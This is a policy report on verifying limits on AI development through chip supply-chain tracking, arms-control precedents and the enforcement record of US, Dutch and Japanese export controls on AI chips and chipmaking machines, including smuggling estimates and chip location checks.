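Tracking new chips successfully would make the search for hidden ones much easier. Inspectors would only have to find chips made before the agreement began, and that stock would shrink as chips failed. Without tracking, a hidden project could keep adding chips, and the search would never end. A limit on AI research therefore depends partly on overseeing chip fabrication.

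### What arms control offers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher would place auditors in AI companies in the same way. An inspector who is there every day learns the normal routine and can follow up small irregularities. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were a brief version of this, but METR was there by invitation and lacked the commission's power to license sites and close them.

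The commission also inspects plants in its own country, whereas an agreement between rivals would put foreign inspectors near valuable secrets. In nuclear arms control, staff from the host country accompany inspectors at all times for this reason.

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further. It lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever done so. This may be because the power deterred cheating or because governments found it too confrontational to use, and the record isn't enough to tell which. An AI agreement could copy this right, along with the convention's provisions for interviewing staff and examining records, but members would still need another source of information to identify suspicious sites.

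Countries can monitor each other by satellite without permission. From SALT I to New START, treaties between Washington and Moscow allowed each side to use its own satellites and similar means to check the other, and barred both from interfering. This arrangement would suit large data centres, and the ban on interference would be worth copying. But verifying the Cold War treaties mostly meant counting missiles, whereas a picture of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are computing. Satellites therefore help with the last of Baker and colleagues' four claims and hardly at all with the others.

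Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from member states' intelligence services rather than through its own work. IFP wants American agencies to track foreign AI chips much as they track fissile material. Countries with weaker intelligence services would have to trust other countries' reports, though the United States and China would each have strong reason to watch the other closely.

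Another lesson is to develop verification tools early, because governments that wait for a treaty before funding them may be unable to agree on one. The US defence research agency ARPA ran Project Vela to develop ways of checking that the Soviet Union kept to the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. Harack and colleagues say that new methods for verifying missiles widened the range of possible agreements before the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

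Scher's closest precedent for chips that run only approved models is digital rights management, which is meant to stop people from copying films and music but has a poor record.

### Privacy and abuse

Scher's list includes sting operations, monitoring software on researchers' work devices, and secure workplaces without personal phones. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower programmes are much less intrusive, which is another reason to start with them.

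The two groups of researchers disagree about lie detection. Scher suggests funding research into better methods, although he notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening staff. Baker and colleagues recognise that a reliable lie detector would make interviews far more useful, but they decline to recommend developing one because governments might abuse it.

Monitoring AI systems instead of people removes some of these problems but creates others. Scher proposes, among other measures, scanning the prompts and outputs of all AI models for signs of forbidden research. A thorough scan would include ordinary users' conversations, so Scher suggests having software do the scanning and involving people only when it flags something. That limits how much inspectors read, but the software would still have access to everything, and whoever controlled it could change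 what it looked for.

Companies and governments worry instead that proving they have kept to an agreement may mean revealing secrets, which would make them less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. The neutral data centre is meant to solve it. A test that returns only yes or no reveals at most one bit of information, while a large model's weights take up trillions of bits. The hard part is making sure nothing else gets out, which would require both sides to inspect the hardware and watch it continuously.

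Verification equipment could also be used as a weapon. If chips worked only with an inspector's approval, that inspector could shut down another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone can block a chip. Alternatively, the chips' owner could issue the approvals while the inspector watched, so the inspector would know about every use but have no veto.

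Their broadest safeguard is to monitor only clusters with thousands of chips, which protects universities and start-ups but misses the kind of experiments that produced half of Barnett's improvements. To cover those, inspectors would have to watch anyone with a single well-equipped server. That would be extremely intrusive and would still miss some servers, since Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small. A limit on large training runs looks much more practical, because inspectors have some chance of checking it and most researchers would never have to deal with inspectors.

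## Supply chain data: how concentrated and how slow chip fabrication is

Tracking new AI chips from the factory is a realistic aim today because each chip passes through very few companies on its way to a server. Tracking would make hidden chips much easier to find.

### From design software to server

To design a typical AI chip such as the Blackwell processor, Nvidia's engineers use software that turns a description of what a circuit should do into a layout of billions of transistors. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the market for this software. The engineers also need a process design kit, a set of files from the manufacturer that specify what its production line can make. Few companies design AI chips on a large scale. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia 65.5% of the AI computing power that the five largest designers shipped in the last quarter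 of 2025. Google's share works out to about 22%.

TSMC prints the layout on silicon wafers, one layer at a time. The finest layers need EUV lithography machines, which only ASML makes. ASML also has 98.7% of the market for older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, according to a June 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project, cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing.

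A finished Blackwell contains two logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. TSMC places the dies and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, using an advanced packaging process called CoWoS. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. Once the processors are tested, other companies build them into servers with circuit boards and networking parts.

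### Lead times

Making a chip on an existing line takes months. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. The memory also has to be ready in time for packaging.

Adding a production line can take years. TSMC began building its first fab in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, took about 32 months, from April 2022 to December 2024. Kumamoto makes older and simpler chips, which may explain part of the difference. Chipmakers usually order EUV machines a year or more ahead, but they can do so during construction.

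Packaging capacity has grown much faster. According to Epoch AI, TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) estimates 130,000 for the end of 2026, about nine times the 2023 level, and reports that TSMC plans to reach 260,000 by 2028.

Memory production has been harder to expand. The shortage began in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to continue through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even for the EUV machines, so more money probably can't shorten the wait much.

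| Step | Main suppliers | Recent pace of expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | No factory needed |
| EUV machines | ASML only | Orders usually placed a year or more ahead |
| Advanced logic | TSMC, about 90% | About 2.5 to 4 years for a new fab |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Shortage from 2025, expected to last through 2027 |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | Capacity roughly doubled in 2025 and was on course to do so again in 2026 |

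### What limits output in late 2026

Packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the limit instead, partly because newer chips need much more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that all three memory makers had effectively sold out.

Since then, other steps have tightened. In June, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters that "we are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). That month, TSMC produced up to 175,000 wafers on its 3-nanometre process, still too few for AI customers (Sohail 2026, *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*). In July, Wei described packaging capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely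 tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Both advanced wafers and packaging were in short supply late in the third quarter (Chen 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). In December, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reported that optical components and circuit boards were also in short supply.

Memory is probably still the tightest step, but these reports don't compare the shortages. More memory alone might raise output only slightly before wafers or packaging ran short.

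The shortages make cheating somewhat harder. A manufacturer with no spare capacity can make unrecorded chips only by delivering fewer to its other customers, who may complain.

### What a fab reveals from outside

A leading-edge fab is very hard to hide. Its clean rooms can cover several football pitches, it draws more than 100 megawatts around the clock, and it needs millions of litres of purified water a day. Satellite images can already reveal data centres that draw a tenth as much power. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus, and ASML's engineers install it and help maintain it. Anyone building a secret fab would therefore have to buy secretly from many specialised suppliers and rely on their staff not to disclose it.

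Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today, and expect this to hold for some years. If dangerous AI came to need far less compute, a smaller and cruder fab might be enough. Even then, they argue, the fab would be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

An outside observer can't tell which chips a fab is making, though. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment use the same advanced wafers, and the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took only about 12% of them in 2025. TSMC could have doubled its output of AI chips by making fewer phone chips, and satellite images would not have shown the change.

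Memory and packaging plants are a better place for inspectors to start counting AI chips. The same four companies took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS capacity by value, so most of what leaves these plants goes into AI chips. Packaging may become less concentrated, however, because the shortage is pushing chip designers towards Intel and contractors such as Amkor.

Outsiders can already make a rough count of AI chips without visiting any plant. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* draws on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Most of its 90% confidence intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the estimate. These estimates are precise enough to show whether chip production is accelerating, though perhaps a few months late.

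The count of AI chips is much too imprecise for verification. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which suggests a total of roughly 40 million now. Missing 1% of the 24 million or so added would leave 240,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for, enough for 24 hidden data centres of the smallest size that satellites can reliably find.

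### Tracking production

Verification would therefore require a record of each chip. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. Their proposal would forbid transfers to anywhere else by default and require any fab that inspectors couldn't track to stop production. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds a global registry and checks on buyers' identities and the chips' location after sale.

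Inspectors could check different companies' records against each other. A million Blackwell processors need two million working logic dies and eight million memory stacks. If the memory makers had shipped 8.4 million stacks, inspectors would want to know where the extra 400,000 went, because they would be enough for 50,000 more processors.

A manufacturer would usually explain missing dies as waste, because every plant discards faulty parts. The easiest way to cheat would therefore be to record good dies as faulty and sell them secretly. To prevent this, inspectors would need to watch the testing and make sure the plant destroyed its rejects.

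Checks could also begin at the design stage. A designer can't use TSMC's lines without TSMC's process design kit, so TSMC could report who received one. TSMC also receives the final layout before making a chip, and examiners could check it for large blocks of repeated arithmetic units and a very wide connection to memory, which are typical of AI processors. Restricting licences for design software would be less effective because software is easy to copy, although a stolen copy would be of little use without a fab willing to accept the design.

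An agreement might also forbid certain improvements, such as denser circuits or faster memory. Inspectors could check for these by opening a sample of finished chips and comparing them with the approved design. Analysts have already taken apart Huawei's Ascend 910C, and a teardown cited by Epoch AI found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The teardown showed where the parts came from, but only after Huawei had obtained them.

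A cap on output would have to limit total computing power, because a company could get around a cap on the number of chips by making each chip bigger. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer ones were more powerful. On Epoch AI's figures, the average Nvidia chip made in 2026 has about as much computing power as 3.9 H100s.

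### How quickly a halt would work

Suppose every fab stopped making logic dies for AI chips today, but packaging plants finished the dies they already had. If chips ship 16 weeks after their dies are made, the world's stock of AI chips would keep growing at its recent rate of 2.6 times a year for 16 weeks. It would reach 2.6<sup>16/52</sup>, or about 1.34, times its current size and then stop growing.

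On a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, that is about 13 million more, almost as many as the world had at the start of 2026. Stopping production at the packaging plants instead would cut the delay to eight weeks and the growth to about 16%.

The table compares halting logic chip production with capping it at today's level, measured in computing power. Today's stock is set to 1.

| Time from the decision | No limit | Production capped at today's level | Production halted |
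|---|---|---|---|
| 16 weeks | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 12 months | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 24 months | 6.8 | 3.5 | 1.3 |

After two years, a halt would leave the world with about a fifth of the chips it would otherwise have had. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a lower estimate of an eleventh, which assumes faster growth and leaves out chips already in production. Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023.

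A ban on building new fabs would take effect much more slowly. If a fab takes three years to build, a ban that began today would not affect output until late 2029, because fabs already under construction could still open. Three more years at the recent growth rate would multiply the stock by about 18. Existing fabs and those under construction might not sustain that rate, but they would still make a great many chips before the ban affected output.

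These calculations count a chip as part of the stock once it ships. Installing it takes longer, so the computing power in use might keep growing for some months after deliveries stopped. Epoch AI's totals also don't subtract retired chips, which makes little difference while the stock is growing quickly. During a long halt, failures would slowly reduce the stock, but the remaining chips would keep working, so a halt could not quickly stop a software explosion.

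### China's separate supply chain

A halt at TSMC would not stop Huawei, whose Ascend processors come mainly from SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million processors from Nvidia. It puts their computing power at 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei.

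Memory is the main limit on Huawei's chip output. About 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and in Epoch AI's model the stockpile runs out this year. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling in ten times China's own supply in 2028 would raise that to only about 11%.

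Logic dies are less scarce. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would be able to make 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and estimated that Huawei's Ascend chips needed at most 20,000. But SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia's new Rubin chips use. Epoch AI expects that SMIC, without EUV machines, will get no further than a 5-nanometre-class process this decade.

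That depends on how quickly China can build its own lithography machines, and the evidence has changed during 2026. In June the AI Futures Project expected China to produce immersion DUV machines on a commercial scale only in the mid-2030s. But according to two unnamed people cited by The Information, a state-backed company in Shanghai began production in July, with the first machines due this year at SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) also reported that production had begun. Immersion DUV machines can make 7-nanometre chips by printing each fine layer in several passes.

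The forecast may still prove right, because a few machines are not commercial scale. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) put the Chinese target at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML. Chinese companies are much stronger in other chipmaking tools. They now outsell the American company KLA in equipment for etching wafers and depositing thin layers on them, though this is easy to do because KLA's main business is inspection equipment.

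A Chinese EUV machine is further off. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt prototype light source in October. ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more. Langdao Silex claims that 90% of the parts are Chinese and that mass production is three to five years away. A light source is only one part of an EUV machine, and the experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks China may be publicising prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless.

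For the next few years, then, China could do little to offset a halt elsewhere. At this year's output of 880,000 H100-equivalents, Huawei would add about 2% a year to a world stock of 40 million. China's own stock would grow by about a fifth a year, because it is much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, or roughly 4 million H100-equivalents on these figures. American officials would be unlikely to accept for long that China's stock was growing while everyone else's was not.

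China's constraint should also ease. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Half of Huawei's chips this year probably already use a partial substitute, slower memory that is easier to make. Inspectors who tracked only high-bandwidth memory would miss those chips.

China also has few advanced fabs, so inspectors could monitor them if Beijing agreed, but Huawei is building more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least according to the chips' paper specifications. An agreement that covered only TSMC and its suppliers would miss a growing share of China's new chips.

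### Better designs, faster construction and the cost of a halt

If governments stopped new fabs but left existing ones running, designers could still get more performance out of each wafer. Nvidia says its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. But part of the improvement between generations comes from using more silicon. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, although its transistors will be only about 20% denser. Most of the rest has to come from larger dies or more of them. A limit on wafers would allow better designs but stop companies from improving chips by using more silicon.

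AI might also shorten the lead times. It already helps with chip design and the calculations behind lithography, but there is little evidence yet that it speeds up construction or wafer processing. Packaging capacity grew about ninefold in three years without robots building the plants, so lead times depend partly on how much companies want to spend. Compared with packaging plants, fabs have more physical steps that are hard to speed up. If AI did speed up those steps, a ban on new fabs would start to affect output sooner, but a country that broke the ban could also finish a fab sooner, leaving inspectors less time to react.

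A halt would be very expensive. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would bring in about $236 billion this year at about $40,000 each, Epoch AI's rough price for a B300. Component suppliers would also lose business from the four US designers, which spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025.

The disruption would also depend on where governments stopped production. Closing every advanced fab in 2025 would have stopped about seven wafers of phone, computer and networking chips for every wafer of AI chips. Halting CoWoS packaging instead would have spared most of those products and taken effect sooner. Packaging is therefore a better place than the fab to stop AI chips, as long as few other companies can do this packaging.

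Much of the loss from a halt would fall on Taiwan and South Korea, where TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are based. These are the three most valuable companies in Asia that are not state-owned. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, so American companies would keep most of the existing chips while their Asian suppliers lost sales of new ones. Taiwan and South Korea would probably want compensation before agreeing to a halt.

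## The enforcement record: what export controls on chips and chipmaking machines have shown

No government has yet ordered chip fabs or packaging plants to halt production. The closest precedent is the export controls that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have placed on sales to China since 2022. These controls cover finished AI chips and the machines that make chips, and the controls on machines have worked much better.

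### How a control works

An export control starts with a technical threshold. For AI chips, the main American measure is total processing performance, which is the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800.

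To sell a chip above the threshold to a buyer in a listed country, a company must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so a rule covering only goods shipped from the United States would miss many of them. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends American licensing to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, which every advanced fab uses. After the sale, officials or the seller may carry out an end-use check, visiting the buyer to see whether the goods are at the location declared in the paperwork.

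Companies design products to fit just under a threshold. The 2022 rule caught only chips that were also very fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed that connection and sold the results to China as the A800 and H800. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts sales of the two at 790,000. The United States closed that gap in 2023, and Nvidia produced the H20, which scores about 2,400. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before a new licence requirement stopped the trade. Despite those sales, the threshold did limit the computing power China received, because the H20s together equalled only about 220,000 H100s.

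### From October 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States requires licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, and restricts Americans from supporting advanced Chinese fabs |
| July 2023 | Japan begins licensing exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands begins licensing ASML's newer immersion DUV machines |
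| October 2023 | The United States tightens its chip thresholds and covers more countries |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands adds two older immersion models |
| December 2024 | The United States adds high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world |
| April 2025 | The United States requires a licence for the H20 |
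| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restriction, and China later restricts H20 imports itself |
| December 2025 | The United States allows sales of the H200, a much stronger chip |
| November 2026 | The United States restricts remote access to chips and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

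The H200 decision was a large concession. The Institute for Progress found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters in December 2025 relied mainly on Hopper chips, the H200's generation.

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad to get around the chip controls, and credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption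 for many American-owned buyers. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the rule's limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

"Significant" means a combined score of more than 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size draws less than a megawatt, far below the 10 megawatts or so at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Enforcement will therefore depend on operators knowing who their customers are and disclosing it. Because an operator can change customers after the chips arrive, the rule covers later changes of use as well as the original sale.

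### How many chips got through

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. Epoch AI made two estimates. For the first, it added up public allegations from 2024 and 2025 of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled the result up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year and allowed for buyers who bypass the vendors, which gave 700,000.

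Blending the two gave a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median was about 3% of the world's AI computing power and about a third of China's. That much computing power would fill 66 data centres of the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central figure | Range |
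|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2025) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, as reported by Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates partly depend on each other. Zakaria started from the figure published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method for its count of vendors. The assumption that a quarter of smuggling is detected is based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total.

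Trade statistics provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such mismatches are common, partly because some countries record where goods were made and others record where they are going next. Price is better evidence that AI chips are involved. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, calculate that servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server.

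Nanos and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, also report more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. At roughly a kilowatt per H100, that would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and more if many of the chips are newer and more efficient. This is close to the top of Epoch AI's range, but the SemiAnalysis figure covers most of an additional year of smuggling. Outsiders can't check much of the underlying data because it is private.

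### What the cases have in common

In the largest case, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026. As Epoch AI describes the indictment, employees sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that couldn't have stored or used them all. The indictment identifies only $510 million worth that reached China, in April and May 2025, but it alleges that brokers diverted most of the front company's orders there.

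The buyer was reportedly OBON, a Bangkok firm. Grunewald (2026) points out in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Comparing the order with the available power could have raised suspicion before the servers shipped. In most of the cases Grunewald reviews, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for.

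Other cases are smaller. Epoch AI's database includes 1,776 H100s that reached China, according to a plea deal involving the company Hao Global. It also includes about 10,000 H100s allegedly diverted through Aperia, a Singaporean cloud company whose chief executive has pleaded not guilty.

The case of Megaspeed, another Singaporean cloud company, shows that an end-use check may leave it unclear where chips are. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia told American officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not published a count. Megaspeed denies smuggling.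 If Nvidia is right, Megaspeed's chips, the largest disputed item after Super Micro on Epoch AI's list, no longer belong there, and Epoch AI's estimate should fall.

The American government had few people to enforce the controls. In 2024 one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* concludes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lacks the scale, tools and reach to follow chips through complex supply chains. Much of the job falls to companies' compliance departments. Fortune (2026) describes these departments as an intended "cure-all", and they have caught some diversions, but they work for the companies that profit from the sales.

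Nvidia used to play down chip smuggling but has since acknowledged it. When banned B300 chips turned up in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. In November 2026, The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that another Chinese data centre had a GB300 rack, one of the most powerful products Nvidia sells. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that on 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled. In his prepared text, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and denied that Nvidia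 had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them.

Renting chips was easier than smuggling them, and until November it was generally legal. Megaspeed placed its servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of the AI computing power available to China.

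The November rule had some effect within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans. A supplier can stop new deliveries very quickly, but chips that have already arrived are much harder to control.

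### Chipmaking machines

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government has withheld the licence since 2019. Without these machines, China's chipmakers have fallen well behind TSMC.

Controls on the older immersion machines came later and worked less well. Chinese fabs had almost a year to stockpile between the American rules of October 2022 and the first Dutch licensing requirement, and the Netherlands took another year to cover two older models. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to about 41% in 2024, partly because of stockpiling and partly because ASML was filling old Chinese orders for machines to make simpler chips. The machines are now in China and will last for many years.

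CSIS notes that SMIC was already using such machines to produce 7-nanometre chips in 2022, before the controls began, which was well beyond what experts had thought possible. However, the repeated printing this requires uses more machine time and tends to produce more faulty chips.

China also stockpiled memory, and Huawei's reserve has softened the effect of the December 2024 controls for about two years. A production freeze would face the same problem if governments negotiated it in public, because every party would have reason to buy as much as possible before the freeze began.

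Suppliers keep more control over chipmaking machines than over chips after a sale. An AI chip will run for years without any help from Nvidia, but a lithography machine needs spare parts, software and specialist engineers. After the October 2022 rules restricted the work Americans could do at advanced Chinese fabs, American toolmakers withdrew staff from some plants within days. Washington has since pressed the Netherlands to limit ASML's servicing too. Refusing to sell new machines doesn't affect the output of those already in China, but ending ASML's servicing would gradually reduce it.

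### Why machines were easier to withhold

Export controls are easier to enforce on chipmaking machines than on chips, mainly because there are far fewer machines. ASML makes about 130 immersion lithography machines a year, while Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI processors in 2026. ASML delivers each machine to a known fab and sends people to install it. An Nvidia chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a cloud company before anyone uses it, and a buyer can hide a rack of chips in any warehouse. A customer in China can also use chips in Malaysia over the internet, which isn't possible with a lithography machine.

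A customer can, however, order chips from a fab abroad under a false name. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS. The machines that made those chips had stayed where they were allowed to be. Since January 2025, American rules have required fabs to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise or its designer is on an approved list. The November 2026 rule gives designers outside that list fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

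Parts are also harder to watch than whole machines, because they are smaller and change hands more easily. No one has published an estimate of smuggled machine parts comparable to Epoch AI's estimate for chips, so part of the apparent difference may be that researchers have looked harder at chips. Less scrutiny could not explain the EUV result, because a working EUV machine in a Chinese fab would soon become obvious from the chips it produced.

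Controls on chipmaking machines take much longer to affect AI than controls on chips. Blocking a chip sale leaves a data centre short within months, but blocking a machine sale has no effect until the fab would have been ready to use the machine. A government trying to slow a software explosion might therefore find chip controls more useful, even though they are easier to evade, because they would take effect this year rather than in 2029.

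### Checking where a chip is

Better location data could make chip controls harder to evade. One method uses signal delay to limit how far a chip can be from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. No signal can travel faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 150*t* kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the practical limit to about 100*t* kilometres.

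Suppose a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 5 milliseconds after sending it a request. The chip must be within 750 kilometres, which rules out every part of China. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A slow reply proves much less, because the chip might be in China or the network might be busy. CSIS reports an objection that smugglers could deceive the system with proxies or artificial delays. Part of the answer is that added delay can only make a chip seem further away. To fake a nearby location, a smuggler would have to extract the secret key and put it in a device near the server, which is why the chip's security matters so much.

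CSIS raises other problems that are harder to dismiss. Some data centres have no outside internet connection, and large operators rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that doesn't respond may just be offline or switched off. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip. Servers in Malaysia that Megaspeed rented to Alibaba would have passed the test.

The cost should be modest. CSIS estimates less than $1 million for a firmware update and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of 100 to 500 servers. Critics warn that major changes to a chip take two or three years, which would matter if firmware proved too easy to tamper with.

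As introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require exporters to verify the location of advanced AI chips within 180 days and to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Commerce and Defense departments would then study stronger features, which the government could make compulsory within two years. The current draft gives exporters more choice. It would accept facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Company attestations would add little to the existing system, which failed to keep track of the chips.

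The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia has since deployed its own system to detect smuggling, Fleet Intelligence, which makes it harder to argue that tracking is impossible.

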